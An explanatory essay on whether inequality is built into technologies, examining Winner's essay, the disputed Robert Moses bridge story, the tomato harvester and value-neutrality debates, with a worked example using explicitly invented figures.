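# Is inequality built into digital technologies, and what follows for their ethical evaluation?

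## What does it mean to say that inequality is built into a technology?

Digital inequality is the uneven division of the benefits and harms of digital technology among groups of people. Examples range from households that cannot afford an internet connection to benefits software that makes more mistakes about poor claimants than about better-off ones. Most researchers accept that such differences exist but disagree about the cause. The cause matters for deciding who should fix the problem and whether an ethical assessment should look at the technology itself or at the society around it.

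There are three competing explanations for why a technology produces unequal results. The design explanation is that its makers chose an objective, a data set, a price or an interface that favours some people over others. Another is that the inequality is an unintended side effect that appeared only once people began to use an otherwise harmless tool. The regulatory explanation is that governments are at fault, because the same technology would have served everybody tolerably well under the right laws, taxes and public services.

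All three appear in *Unintended by Design* (Parvin and Pollock 2020), in a conversation composed from several real ones. A feminist scholar meets an enthusiast for "smart city" traffic control, in which a central command centre would clear a path for ambulances. She raises mass surveillance, the risk of hacking, widening disparities, and the long wait patients would still face at the hospital. He agrees that there are always unintended consequences and, when pressed, says that dealing with them is a matter for policy. Parvin and Pollock object to both replies. They argue that the problems were foreseeable, whether or not anyone intended them, and that setting them aside while planning the system is itself a design decision.

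The regulatory explanation still has serious defenders. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, points to the Industrial Revolution, when workers' pay trailed far behind output for decades and caught up only after countries introduced labour laws, schooling and social insurance. This history gives the explanation some support, but the machines also changed over those decades, so the new laws and institutions may not fully explain why pay caught up.

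The design explanation comes mostly from science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, in *What is STS?*, traces the field to the years between the world wars and describes two streams of work that later merged. One examines science and technology as social institutions, with their own habits and commitments. The other examines their effects on society and how to control them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, the field took shape under its present name in the 1980s. By then the political theorist Langdon Winner had published the essay that is the starting point for most later arguments about the politics of objects. Parvin (2023), in *Just Design*, reviews research on American office furniture, in which secretaries got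 a small chair with a modest seat and a separate back while executives got a large and sturdy one. She also discusses identity databases that offer only fixed categories of male and female, and so fail to recognise transgender people.

### Which inequality?

The literature uses the word "inequality" for at least four things, and a chair, a database and a traffic system produce different sorts of it.

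The oldest topic is access to technology. In 1994 only 11 percent of American households were online; by late 1998 the figure was 26.2 percent, and less than two years later it was 41.5 percent. Given this growth, DiMaggio and Hargittai (2001) predicted in *From the 'Digital Divide' to 'Digital Inequality'* that whether people had a connection would soon matter less than differences among those who did. They named five such differences: equipment, freedom to use it without supervision or time limits, skill, help from other people, and what people go online to do. The same questions now arise with AI. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, cites reporting that people in affluent parts of the United States use AI more than people in disadvantaged regions. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, apply the idea to AI agents, programs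 that carry out multistep tasks on someone's behalf. They ask whether a person can get an agent, how good it is, and how many she can run at once.

Access to a system is separate from treatment by it, because a person may have full access to something that works badly for her. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, distinguish people who have no access, people who have an inferior version, and people who have access only to something harmful. They describe research in which voice assistants often failed to understand speakers of African-American Vernacular English, who felt alienated and changed how they spoke to get a result. That adaptation makes the fault harder for developers to detect. A system can also harm people who don't use it, as when police officers rely on face recognition that is less able to tell Black faces apart and jail the wrong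 person.

Economists usually use "inequality" to mean inequality of income and wealth. Whether a technology will increase or reduce it is often unclear in advance. *Digital inequalities 3.0* (Robinson, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) calls the effects of work platforms such as Uber and Amazon Mechanical Turk ambiguous in principle, because the platforms may open jobs to people whom the ordinary labour market kept out, but much of the work is low-paid and unprotected. It also reports that well-educated people with full-time jobs have taken up cleaning, moving and driving through platforms, crowding out the less educated workers who used to do these jobs.

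The last is power, meaning who can watch, direct or bargain with whom. Robinson and colleagues stress the gap between the few people who can create or change digital systems and the many who can only use them. Sharp and colleagues expect a similar gap in negotiations, where a firm's agents may face a consumer who has a weaker agent or none.

These four can change in different directions. A work platform can widen access to jobs while shifting bargaining power from workers to the platform and its clients. Anyone who says that a technology "has inequality built in" therefore needs to specify which inequality, between which groups, and compared with what.

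### Design, context and what changes when

A system's *design* is the set of choices fixed before anyone uses it: its objective, data, categories, defaults, interface, pricing rules and hardware. Its *context* is everything around it that affects its results, including users, institutions, markets and law.

Designers often use the word "design" more broadly. Parvin quotes a favourite definition by the economist Herbert Simon, for whom design covers activities aimed at "changing existing situations to preferred ones". This breadth has its uses, but it makes a new tax law a design too, so nobody who adopts the definition can ask whether a problem lies in the design or in the law. Even the narrower definition leaves some borderline cases. A button marked "appeal this decision" is part of the design, while the official who reads the appeal is part of the context. A premium subscription is a pricing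 rule and therefore part of the design, although the pressure to charge for it comes from the market. If software makers update their product every week, each version counts as a design.

An effect is a *design-level property* if it changes when the design changes and the context stays the same. A *design comparison* tests for this by varying the design in a fixed context and measuring who gains and who loses. Suppose better-off families get more from a tutoring app because their children have quieter homes to study in. If every other version of the app would produce the same gap, the gap is not a design-level property. If a version with short offline lessons would shrink the gap, then it is a design-level property, even though noisy homes are also part of the cause.

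The definition depends on whether a different design, used in the same setting, would have left people better or worse off. The design does not have to be the only cause, and it hardly could be. DiMaggio and Hargittai treat patterns of digital inequality as the joint product of firms' strategic choices, consumers' responses and government policies. Nor does the effect have to be something an engineer could find by reading the code.

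### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that inequality is built into a technology can be modest or very ambitious, and it helps to distinguish three versions.

The *contributing* claim is that the design makes a difference in some particular context. Suppose a town council accepts applications only through a website made for desktop computers. Residents who have only a phone, or no connection, lose out, and a paper form or a page that works on a phone would have spared many of them. *Designing Digital Services for Equitable Access* (McDonald, 2021) traces such choices to the 1990s, when the American agency that first documented the digital divide assumed that people would go online by fixed-line broadband on a personal computer. A generation of service providers designed for that setup, while much of the world went online by mobile phone. In a town where every household has a computer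 and broadband, the same website may exclude nobody, but the contributing claim still holds because it concerned only the original town.

The *robust* claim is that the effect recurs across the realistic contexts in which people use the technology. A voice assistant that mishears speakers of a dialect will presumably mishear them in the kitchen, in the car and on the telephone to the bank. *Values in Technology and Disclosive Computer Ethics* (Brey, 2009) gives the most careful account of this claim. Brey calls such recurring effects built-in consequences. They are relative to a set of typical uses, and they normally occur unless the context is highly unusual or someone takes extraordinary steps to prevent them. Brey accepts that no single consequence follows from every use, since a hammer can drive nails, flatten dough or kill someone, but he denies that this matters. A petrol car burns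 fuel and pollutes in its central uses, the ones that explain why manufacturers go on making cars, even though it can also serve as a museum piece or a barricade.

The *inherent* claim is that no workable design of that kind avoids the effect. A one-way mirror, for example, lets people on one side watch people on the other without being seen, and if both sides could see equally well, it would be an ordinary window. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), a review of research on fairness in software engineering and the human sciences, found seven studies in which researchers argue that certain technologies, such as surveillance systems, cannot be made fair at all, so the question is whether anyone should develop them. Such a claim can be true merely by definition, as it is for the mirror. If "surveillance" means watching people who cannot watch back, then it is unequal by definition and no one has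 discovered anything. The claim is substantial, and much harder to prove, if the word means any use of cameras in public places.

Evidence for a weaker version of the claim that inequality is built into a technology is not enough to establish a stronger one. Researchers who compare designs once, in one town, can show that a design contributed to inequality there. To show that the effect is robust, they need comparisons in several contexts, preferably including those where sceptics expect it to vanish, because conditions elsewhere (a helpful library, a different law, a richer population) might cancel it. Even many such comparisons cannot show that the effect is inherent if they cover only one or two designs. That requires an argument about all the workable designs, including those that nobody has built.

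If critics show that another version of a system would have done the same job with a smaller gap, they usually weaken the claim that the gap is inherent, because they have shown that the makers could have avoided part of it. The distinction also affects what to do, since an avoidable gap is a reason to redesign the technology and an inherent one may be a reason to refuse it.

Much apparent disagreement comes from mixing these versions up. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, warned in *Harms of AI* (2021) that unregulated AI might fuel inequality and push down wages, while granting that there was not yet conclusive evidence that these harms were imminent or substantial. He added that they are "not inherent to the nature of AI technologies" and come from how people are currently using and developing AI. He rejects only the claim that the harms are inherent, though he could be misread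 as rejecting the design explanation too. His view is compatible with present designs contributing to the harms, since he lists development among the causes and calls for policies to redirect AI research as well as for regulation.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how one might work out how much of an unequal outcome is due to design, and why that question may have no answer.

Suppose an agency uses software to help decide claims for a disability allowance open to people of any income. The software comes in two designs. If a document is missing, Design A refuses the claim, while Design B sends a reminder and waits. The agency may or may not have a staffed appeals office. The outcome of interest is the gap in wrongful refusals, which is the percentage of poor claimants' valid claims that the agency refuses, minus the same percentage for better-off claimants.

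| Invented figures, in percentage points | No appeals office | Staffed appeals office |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 12 | 8 |
| Design B | 6 | 2 |

The columns show that replacing A with B cuts the gap by 6 points either way, from 12 to 6 without an appeals office and from 8 to 2 with one. The rows show that adding the office cuts the gap by 4 points whichever software the agency runs. Together the two changes account for the 10 points between the worst arrangement and the best, and it is fair to attribute 6 of them to design and 4 to context. The remaining 2 points have some other cause.

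Evaluators comparing designs need to report the rate of wrongful refusals for each group as well as the gap between groups. A gap of 2 percentage points might mean that the agency wrongly refuses 5 percent of poor claimants and 3 percent of the others, or 30 percent and 28 percent. A design could also close the gap by treating better-off claimants worse, which would look like a success if evaluators measured only the gap.

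The division into 6 and 4 depended on the unstated assumption that the reminder and the appeals office prevent different mistakes, but they could instead prevent the same ones.

| Invented figures, in percentage points | No appeals office | Staffed appeals office |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | 12 | 2 |
| Design B | 2 | 2 |

Now either remedy alone removes the whole 10 points, and adding the other achieves nothing more. So design accounts for all 10 points if there is no appeals office and none of them if there is one. The remedies' separate effects add up to 20 points, but the gap shrank by only 10. Crediting each remedy with 5 points would make the total correct, but no change the agency could actually make lowers the gap by 5 points. The share due to design has no single value, and better data would not supply one.

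The opposite pattern is also possible. Suppose design A gives no reasons for a refusal, design B does, and poor claimants can win an appeal only if they know the reasons. The gap might then fall from 12 points to 2 if the agency has both design B and an appeals office, but stay at 12 otherwise. An evaluator who compared the designs only where there was no appeals office would find no difference and wrongly conclude that design was irrelevant. This is a practical reason to compare designs in more than one context.

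If the agency whose figures were 12, 2, 2 and 2 runs design A with no appeals office, the gap is 12 points. A critic who says that the inequality is built into the software is right, because switching to design B would remove 10 points of it with everything else unchanged. Her colleague blames bad regulation, since the government never required an appeals office, and he is also right, because opening one would remove the same 10 points. Robert Merton, a sociologist, made the general point in 1936 that consequences come from "the interplay of the action and the objective situation, the conditions of action", in a passage that Parvin and Pollock quote. "Built in" and "badly regulated" can both be true of the same system, so proving one does not rebut the other. The two remedies may still differ in cost, in speed and in how long they last. For example, if the agency opens an appeals office but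 keeps design A, the gap returns to 12 points when someone cuts the office's budget.

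## Can the design of an object decide who gains and who loses?

The benefits software in the worked example was invented. The best-known collection of real cases is in Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). It starts from the objection most readers would raise, that people have politics and things do not. On that view, blaming a machine for an injustice excuses the people behind it. Winner partly agrees. He grants that scholars who look for the social and economic forces behind a technology have corrected the naive belief that technology develops by its own logic and then moulds society to fit. But taken literally, their view implies that technical things do not matter at all, and that nothing is left to explain once they have found the powerful people behind a machine. Winner wants to study the objects as well as the people.

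Winner uses "politics" to mean arrangements of power and authority among people, and what people do within those arrangements. His main concern is therefore power, though several of his cases also involve jobs and income. He argues against the value-neutrality thesis, the view that technologies contain no values and only their uses can be judged. He argues that people can settle a dispute in their community by how they design or arrange a device. He also makes the stronger argument that some technologies require or strongly favour a particular political order, whatever their detailed design.

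### The bridges over the Long Island parkways

Robert Moses directed the building of New York's roads, parks and bridges from the 1920s to the 1970s. About two hundred low overpasses cross his parkways on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Winner, drawing on Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*, wrote that Moses specified low bridges to keep out buses, which were twelve feet tall. Upper-class and comfortable middle-class white people owned cars and could drive to Jones Beach, Moses's celebrated public park. Poor and Black New Yorkers normally used public transport, so the bridges kept them off the parkways. Moses also vetoed a railway extension to the beach.

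If this is true, Moses used bridges to do what would otherwise have required an ordinance, and most drivers never noticed that anyone had made a decision. The, story became the standard example in the field, but the evidence for it is thin. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced Caro's account of the motive to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, was Caro's only source for the instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, recalled noticing a low bridge as he drove, buying a yardstick and measuring eleven feet of clearance at the kerb of the next one. He told Caro this almost half a century after Moses began building, and he had inferred the motive from the height of the bridges rather than heard it from Moses.

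Joerges also disputed the effect. American parkways generally barred trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, and he found only one apparent exception, the Memorial Parkway from Washington to Mount Vernon, which admitted buses after a long and heated debate. People could also reach the beaches without the parkways, since ordinary roads ran beside and across them and a railway had served Long Island since 1877. Engineers who wrote to Joerges thought the low bridges made sense, because raising them would have been expensive and the rules kept tall vehicles off the parkways anyway. In a 1951 report to the mayor, Moses blamed an 80-cent one-way fare for sending low-income families to overcrowded Coney Island instead.

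In *Buttigieg’s ‘Systemic Racism’ Claim Is the Leftist Myth About Robert Moses*, the historian Vincent Cannato cites a bus company's timetable from the summer of 1937 that lists several daily routes from Flushing, in Queens, to Jones Beach. He also notes that fewer than 5 percent of the city's residents were African-American in 1930, so most of the people whom low bridges kept out would have been white workers. The bridges would still have produced an inequality, but mainly one of class.

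Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, had long doubted the story, according to History News Network's *Fact Check*, which reprints parts of a 2021 Washington Post article. In 2017 he measured the 20 original bridges and overpasses on the Southern State Parkway, which Moses built, and compared them with 20 on other parkways of the period. Moses's bridges were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had apparently been right. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* gives his average for the eastbound side as 107.6 inches, just under nine feet, with four bridges below eight feet. Kenneth Jackson, a historian of New York, remained unconvinced. He told the Post that the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges had attributed their height to cost.

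Campanella's measurements are evidence against the idea that Moses merely copied the usual height, and to that extent they support Shapiro. They do not establish a motive, because a builder who wanted to save money would also build low. They also do not show that building lower than usual kept anyone out, since a bridge a foot or two higher would still stop a twelve-foot bus. Judging whether the height excluded people requires a comparison with a bridge tall enough to let such a bus through.

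That comparison is awkward for Winner. If Moses had built every bridge fourteen feet high but the ban on buses had stayed, no bus could have used the parkway legally. If the state had lifted the ban but left the low bridges, buses still could not have got through. Only both changes together would have opened the parkway to buses, just as the hypothetical claimants gained from hearing the reasons for a refusal only if there was also an appeals office. So while the ban lasted, the height of the bridges probably made little difference to who reached the beach.

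The bridges did make the exclusion harder to undo. Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, treats them as a physical constraint that enforces a legal one, and cites a 2018 crash in which a bus full of students hit an overpass. Bus companies only had to win an argument to use the road to Mount Vernon, but on Long Island they would also have had to find someone to pay for new bridges. Caro also reported an administrative barrier: buses needed permits to enter state parks, and Black groups who chartered buses found the permits very hard to get.

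### Whether anyone can settle the story

The sociologists Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper thought that both sides were asking the wrong question. *Do artefacts have ambivalence?* (Woolgar and Cooper, 1999) included a bus timetable that seemed to refute the story. A post on the mailing list of SIGCIS, a group of historians of computing, quotes them as saying they had discussed publishing the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published". But in the article they called the story an urban legend, which changes as people retell it and which nobody can finally debunk. They also complained that Joerges, like Winner, was still arguing about what Moses had intended. Their position is close to what constructivists call interpretive flexibility, the idea that different groups can give the same artifact different meanings and uses.

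Joerges (1999), in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, replied that urban legends are anonymous and almost never rest on traceable documents, whereas this story has known authors and sources. He preferred to call it a parable, a well-made tale that teachers should handle with care, and he expected scholars to cite it less in future. He said that Moses's intentions played no significant part in his argument, that his own version was not definitive, and that he had deliberately chosen revisionist historians to argue against Winner's kind of theory. These admissions are a reason to give more weight to the timetable and the measurements than to his portrait of Moses.

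Woolgar and Cooper have a point about motives, which may now be impossible to establish. But their doubts do not apply to the clearances, because a twelve-foot bus cannot pass under a nine-foot bridge, whatever anyone believes about the builder. As for Joerges's forecast, the story still circulates. Pete Buttigieg, then the American transportation secretary, repeated it in 2021, and philosophers were discussing it in 2026.

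Joerges also argued more generally that the power of a building or a bridge lies in people's rights over it, such as who may use it and who may keep others out. He thought one can only rarely, and only in trivial senses, show that limits on who can use an object come from its form. If he is right, we would have to give up most of Winner's first argument along with the bridge example.

### Steps, benches and a foundry

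A flight of steps can keep someone who uses a wheelchair out of a courthouse they have every legal right to enter. Winner describes how disabled Americans organised in the 1970s and pointed out how buses, buildings, pavements and plumbing fixtures shut many of them out of public life. He thinks these designs came more from long neglect than from any wish to exclude. Designers began to change them once the movement had made the problem visible.

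This case supports the robust claim. Steps stop a wheelchair in rich towns and poor ones, and under any law, unless someone carries the person up. Brey's account of built-in consequences allows for such extraordinary measures. The case does not support the inherent claim, because builders know how to make ramps and lifts. The exclusion matters even if the physics is trivial, as Joerges might say, because it can keep a person out of a courthouse.

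There are also clearer examples of deliberate exclusion than the parkways. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, cite the philosopher Robert Rosenberger's work on public benches with armrests, which make it impossible for homeless people to lie down. The effect of this design is clear without an old interview to explain it. Without the armrests, a person could sleep on the same bench in any city where the police allowed it.

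Besides the bridges, Winner's example of deliberate design is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper works in Chicago. In the mid-1880s McCormick added new and largely untested pneumatic moulding machines to its foundry, at an estimated cost of $500,000. The historian Robert Ozanne, whom Winner follows, found that the machines made worse castings than the old process and at a higher cost, which casts doubt on efficiency as the motive. McCormick was fighting the National Union of Iron Molders at the time, and unskilled workers could run the new machines. He could therefore do without the skilled men who had organised the local branch, or, as he put it, "weed out the bad element among the men". He abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

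The poor results are persuasive evidence of the owner's motive, since someone who only wanted cheap castings had little reason to pay more for bad ones over three years. It is less clear how much the machines contributed to the union's defeat. The Chicago police were repressing the labour movement at the time, which Winner mentions along with the Haymarket Square bombing, so the union might have lost even without the machines. The same machines could not have had this effect in a foundry without a union. The case therefore supports the contributing claim for one employer in one city.

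### The tomato harvester

The mechanical tomato harvester is Winner's best example of inequality that nobody intended. Researchers at the University of California worked on it from the late 1940s. The machine crosses a field once, cutting the plants and shaking the fruit loose. The newest models of the 1970s also sorted the tomatoes electronically into containers that held up to 25 tons. Before the machine, crews of farmworkers went through each field three or four times, picking the ripe tomatoes and leaving the rest to grow. The machine damaged the fruit, so researchers bred tougher tomatoes, which turned out to be less tasty.

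The harvester cut costs by about five to seven dollars a ton compared with hand-picking, but each machine cost more than $50,000. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973. Total production rose substantially, so the average grower's output must have risen more than sixfold. Winner cites an estimate that mechanisation had eliminated 32,000 jobs in the industry by the late 1970s.

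The price of the machine probably mattered so much because a small farm would take far longer to recover it. If the saving of five to seven dollars per ton does not already allow for the purchase price, and we ignore interest and repairs, a grower has to harvest roughly 7,100 to 10,000 tons to recover $50,000. A farm that grows 5,000 tons a year gets its money back within two years, but one that grows 500 tons needs 14 to 20 years. If the large farm then sells its crop more cheaply, the small one also earns less for each ton.

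Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, explicitly cleared the developers of the machine and the hard tomato of any wish to concentrate the industry. Winner argues that agricultural research at America's public universities had for decades tended to favour large agribusiness. Scientific knowledge, invention and corporate profit reinforced one another, so people who meant no harm produced a machine that suited large farms. In such cases, he writes, "the technological deck has been stacked" long in advance, and it is a mistake to look for someone with bad intentions.

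When Winner was writing, lawyers from California Rural Legal Assistance were suing the university on behalf of farmworkers and others. They argued that it was spending tax money on projects that benefited a handful of private interests at the expense of farmworkers, small farmers and consumers, and asked the court to stop the practice. The university denied the charges and said that accepting them would mean giving up all research with any potential practical use. This reply would be strong if the only choice were between this harvester and none, but a university that takes small farms seriously might also ask whether engineers could build a smaller machine or growers could share a large one.

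The lost jobs and the lost farms support different versions of the claim. Any machine that replaces picking crews will eliminate picking jobs wherever growers would otherwise have hired people, so the loss of this work is close to robust. Whether the pickers end up poorer depends on what other work they can find. The concentration of farming depended more on circumstances. A cheaper machine, a hire service or a growers' cooperative might have kept more small farms in business, so here the evidence supports the contributing claim at most.

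Even that is uncertain, because the figures compare two dates rather than two designs. Some of the 3,400 growers might have stopped growing tomatoes anyway, and estimating how many would require a comparison with a similar crop or region without the harvester. The figures also omit how much of the saving reached shoppers as lower prices, so they give an incomplete account of who gained.

### Whether to adopt a technology, and which features to give it

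Winner distinguishes two decisions about a technology that can change how a community divides power and wealth. The more visible one is whether to develop and adopt the technology at all, as in the disputes of his time over pesticides, highways and nuclear reactors. The other is which features it will have, and this often remains open after the first is settled. A company with permission to build a power line still has to choose its route and the design of its towers, and an organisation that has decided to buy computers still has to choose the programs and how people will get access to them. McCormick made the first kind of decision when he bought the moulding machines. The people who later added electronic sorters to the tomato harvester were choosing a feature, and Winner says this changed the machine's effect on wealth and power in Californian agriculture.

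His neatest example of a choice of features comes from the historian David Noble's study of automated machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts in factories. A record/playback tool stores a machinist's movements as they make the first part by hand, then repeats them. A numerical control tool follows a program that someone can write in an office. The two have similar basic electronic and mechanical components, but Noble found that the choice between them had crucial consequences for the struggle between managers and workers on the shop floor.

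If the tool copies a machinist, managers still need his skill, which gives him leverage in bargaining over pay or the pace of work. If it follows a program written in the office, he may do little more than load the metal and watch.

In form, this is the closest Winner's essay comes to a design comparison, since the same factory could install either tool. But Noble's study was still in progress, and Winner gives no figures for wages, jobs or control over the work. A strong union might also win its members the right to write the programs, so the result could differ from one factory to another, and the case supports only the contributing claim.

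According to Winner, people have the most freedom when they first introduce a technology. After that, their choices become fixed in equipment, investment and habit. He compares early technical decisions to laws, which set a framework that may last for generations, and thinks these decisions deserve the same public attention. The comparison fits the parkways well, even if Caro was wrong about Moses's motive.

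### Technologies that require a political order

In all these cases someone could have built a similar object with different results. Winner's stronger argument concerns technologies that allow no such alternative. A society that chooses them therefore also chooses a form of political life. His main historical source is Friedrich Engels, who wrote against the anarchists in 1872. Engels asked his readers to imagine that workers owned the cotton mills after a revolution. Even then, he argued, somebody would have to coordinate the many operations of spinning, and the steam engine would set their timing, so the workers would still have to keep regular hours and obey. He thought the same was true of railways and ships at sea. Karl Marx, however, argued in *Capital* that modern machinery would eventually make the hierarchical division of labour obsolete. The two were close collaborators writing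 about the same kind of factory, so their disagreement shows how hard it is to tell which social arrangements a machine requires.

Winner draws two distinctions to make such claims easier to assess. First, a technology may *require* certain social conditions, in the practical sense that a car requires wheels, or it may only be *strongly compatible* with them. Second, the conditions may be *internal* to the system, like the chain of command on a ship, or *external*, in the society around it.

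The atom bomb is Winner's clearest example of a technology that requires a particular form of authority, and the requirement is internal to the system that controls it. Because the bomb is so lethal, the people who hold it need a centralised and rigidly hierarchical chain of command, closed to anything that might make its use unpredictable. A democracy needs this as much as a dictatorship does. Winner does not conclude that a country with atom bombs must be authoritarian as a whole, but he says democracies have to find ways to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading into the rest of their politics.

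The claim about solar power is weaker and concerns conditions outside the technical system. Its advocates argued that spreading solar equipment widely makes more technical sense than concentrating it in large plants, and that local communities can understand and control what they own. They concluded that solar power is more compatible with a democratic and equal society than coal, oil or nuclear power, but they did not say that it requires one. Winner doubted that solar power was intrinsically democratic. He thought its social results would depend on the particular hardware and on the institutions people set up to supply the energy.

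Winner was much more worried about nuclear power, especially if the industry began to recycle plutonium as fuel. Thieves or terrorists might steal some of it, and governments might respond with background checks, wiretaps, informers and even martial law. Drawing on a legal study by Russell Ayres, he expected such measures to seem compelling once the plants were running and the risk of theft was real, even though no government would strictly have to adopt them.

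Large industrial systems are the hardest to classify. The business historian Alfred Chandler argued that railways needed a hierarchy of managers to move goods and passengers safely and on time, and that small family firms usually could not handle such work. Supporters of workers' control pointed to assembly teams in Swedish car plants and to worker-managed factories in Yugoslavia. Winner concluded that many large systems are highly compatible with central control but left open whether they require it.

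Only the bomb clearly supports the inherent claim, and only for power within the organisation that controls it. Even here, saying that the bomb "requires" strict control involves a judgement about acceptable risk, because a bomb under loose control would still explode, but hardly anyone would accept that danger. People may reasonably disagree about the standard for a railway or a factory. A manager who calls hierarchy necessary may mean that trains would crash without it, or only that they would run late or earn less. Winner saw this problem and complained that appeals to practical necessity tend to crowd out claims about liberty and justice. Anyone who makes such an appeal should have to say exactly what would fail under another arrangement. The answer may also depend on the circumstances, since a ship at sea may well need a captain and an obedient crew, but in Winner's example a ship out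 of service at the dock needs only a caretaker.

### Software that keeps changing

A social media feed may change noticeably from one year to the next, while bridges, benches and harvesters stay much the same. *Arrangements of Power* (Fox and Cressman, 2026) collects recent work on Winner's legacy, and two of its chapters disagree about how well his model fits systems like social media feeds.

Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, applies it to AI and the internet with few changes. Williams knows the objections to the bridge story but keeps it, and draws the general lesson that people build their values into what they make, consciously or not. In one of the chapter's examples, Williams connects Facebook's harm to women and girls with its origin in a website for rating pictures of women. The origin is weak evidence by itself, because the company has rebuilt the product many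 times since. Comparing two current versions of its feed would be a better test.

Longo and Coeckelbergh doubt that the model carries over so easily. They think Moses's bridges not only blocked buses but also helped make segregation part of ordinary life. But the bridges could do this only because they were stable and lasted for decades. The algorithms behind a TikTok or Instagram feed continually recalibrate themselves, using what users do today to select what they see tomorrow. Longo and Coeckelbergh therefore reject the idea that such a system simply contains a fixed set of political choices. They acknowledge that platforms also have more durable features, such as their moderation policies, but attribute the larger political effects to the constant recalibration.

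Their argument is about the nature of these systems, and they do not measure who gains or loses. They also overlook the system's objective, which need not change with each recalibration. If engineers set a feed to maximise viewing time, that objective stays in place until somebody changes it, however often the system adjusts its predictions. Researchers can compare this feed with one that has a different objective, even though both change from day to day. They can also vary the data that the company collects or the limits on what the feed may show. So Winner's question about the choice of features still makes sense for an algorithm.

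Constant updating does make the answers less durable. The clearance of a bridge stays the same until someone rebuilds the bridge or the road, but a finding about a feed may be out of date within months. To show that a feed's effect is robust, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over time as well as in different places. They would also have to decide how long to run each test. Users' habits are part of the context when the test begins, but the system soon learns from them, so the two feeds may come to differ as much because of their users as because of the original difference in design.

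Winner's account of how choices become fixed also needs adjusting for software. Equipment is less of an obstacle, since a company can change its code overnight, but investment and habit can still hold a design in place. If a company makes its money from viewing time, and advertisers and video makers have built their businesses around the same measure, it may keep optimizing for viewing time for years while it updates everything else.

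## Does it matter whether anyone intended the inequality?

Nobody seems to have planned the loss of California's small tomato farms, and historians may never settle what Moses intended when he built his bridges. If an inequality is built into a technology only when someone meant to put it there, the tomato harvester doesn't count as an example. Neither do most digital systems, since few software makers set out to make anyone worse off.

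Philosophers have usually approached this problem by asking whether an object can contain values. Two of them discuss the same product, a Hewlett-Packard camera that caused a controversy in 2009. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, describes a widely watched video in which the camera tracks a white woman's face as it moves but not a Black man's. A video of two people can't establish a product's error rate. But suppose the camera was worse at finding dark-skinned faces in general, and nobody at the company wanted this. The dispute is then about whether the inequality was built into the camera or only arose from the circumstances around it.

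### Pitt's defence of neutrality

Many people believe the value-neutrality thesis, but few have defended it. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who wrote that GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and now helps deliver pizzas. But he names only one philosopher who has argued for the thesis at length, Joseph Pitt, who published his case in 2014.

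Pitt defines a value as "an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs" that motivates people to act. Costa and Andrade (2024), in *On the Neutrality and Values of Artifacts*, explain his reasons in detail but reject his conclusion that artifacts have no values of their own. Pitt argues that any artifact results from many decisions by people who want different things, so it is arbitrary to pick one value as the artifact's own. Users disagree as well. His university's football stadium may represent prestige to the university's president and a professional career to a player, while someone else thinks it contradicts what a university is for. Pitt also argues that nobody can find the values in an artifact. A drawing of one of Moses's overpasses shows its height and other measurements, such as the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks which of these numbers is the racism. He attributes the racism,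 if there was any, to Moses himself. Finally, Pitt suspects that people who find values in machines want something other than themselves to blame. In 2023 he similarly argued that bias in face recognition comes from the programmers, who trained the algorithms with biased instructions and data.

Costa and Andrade reply that the programmers may have had no bias. The prejudice may come from the society they work in, and the product will still serve some people worse than others. They also think Pitt overlooks what artifacts are for. An engineer may join a project for the salary, but we learn what kind of thing the product is from its function, not from that motive. Heyndels adds that Pitt's definition confuses what people endorse, such as fairness, with their act of endorsing it. If values are acts or motives, it is true by definition that objects cannot contain them, and Pitt himself had said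 he did not want to win that way.

However, a defender of neutrality can drop the definition and make the harder-to-answer claim that any value a critic finds in an object could be stated as a fact about its makers or users. "The camera is racist" becomes "the engineers tested it on too few Black faces" and "Black customers got a worse product", which seems to leave no value in the camera itself. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024) come close to this position in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, though not to defend Pitt. They hold that only human beings have values, and that people attribute values to AI systems because of what the systems do.

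Someone who holds this view can still accept that objects make an enormous difference. *Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) retells an example from the philosophers Peterson and Spahn, in which a terrorist presses a button on a suitcase that he believes contains an atomic bomb. Ten million people die if the bomb is there and nobody dies if it isn't, though his intention is the same in both cases. Peterson and Spahn therefore hold only a weak version of neutrality, which allows technology to affect how we judge someone's actions.

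The restatement works better for a word like "racist", which normally describes attitudes, than for the inequality. "Black customers got a worse product" is a sentence about users, but it is true partly because of how the camera detects faces, and it might have been false if the same customers had bought a different camera. A critic can therefore stop attributing values to objects and still call the inequality a design-level property.

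### What might put a value into an object

Most philosophers in this debate think the camera itself is also open to moral criticism, but they disagree about what makes it so and whether an unintended inequality can count.

Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes argue that the values an object embodies depend on what its designers intended. On their account, as Tollon describes it, an object embodies a value if someone designed it for that value and its designed properties can serve the value in suitable circumstances. A sea dike embodies safety because its purpose is to protect people from floods. A kitchen knife does not embody health, even if a cook uses it to prepare healthy food, because its function is only to cut. Van de Poel and Kroes also distinguish the value an object embodies from the value people realise by using it, so a dike could embody safety and still fail in an exceptional storm.

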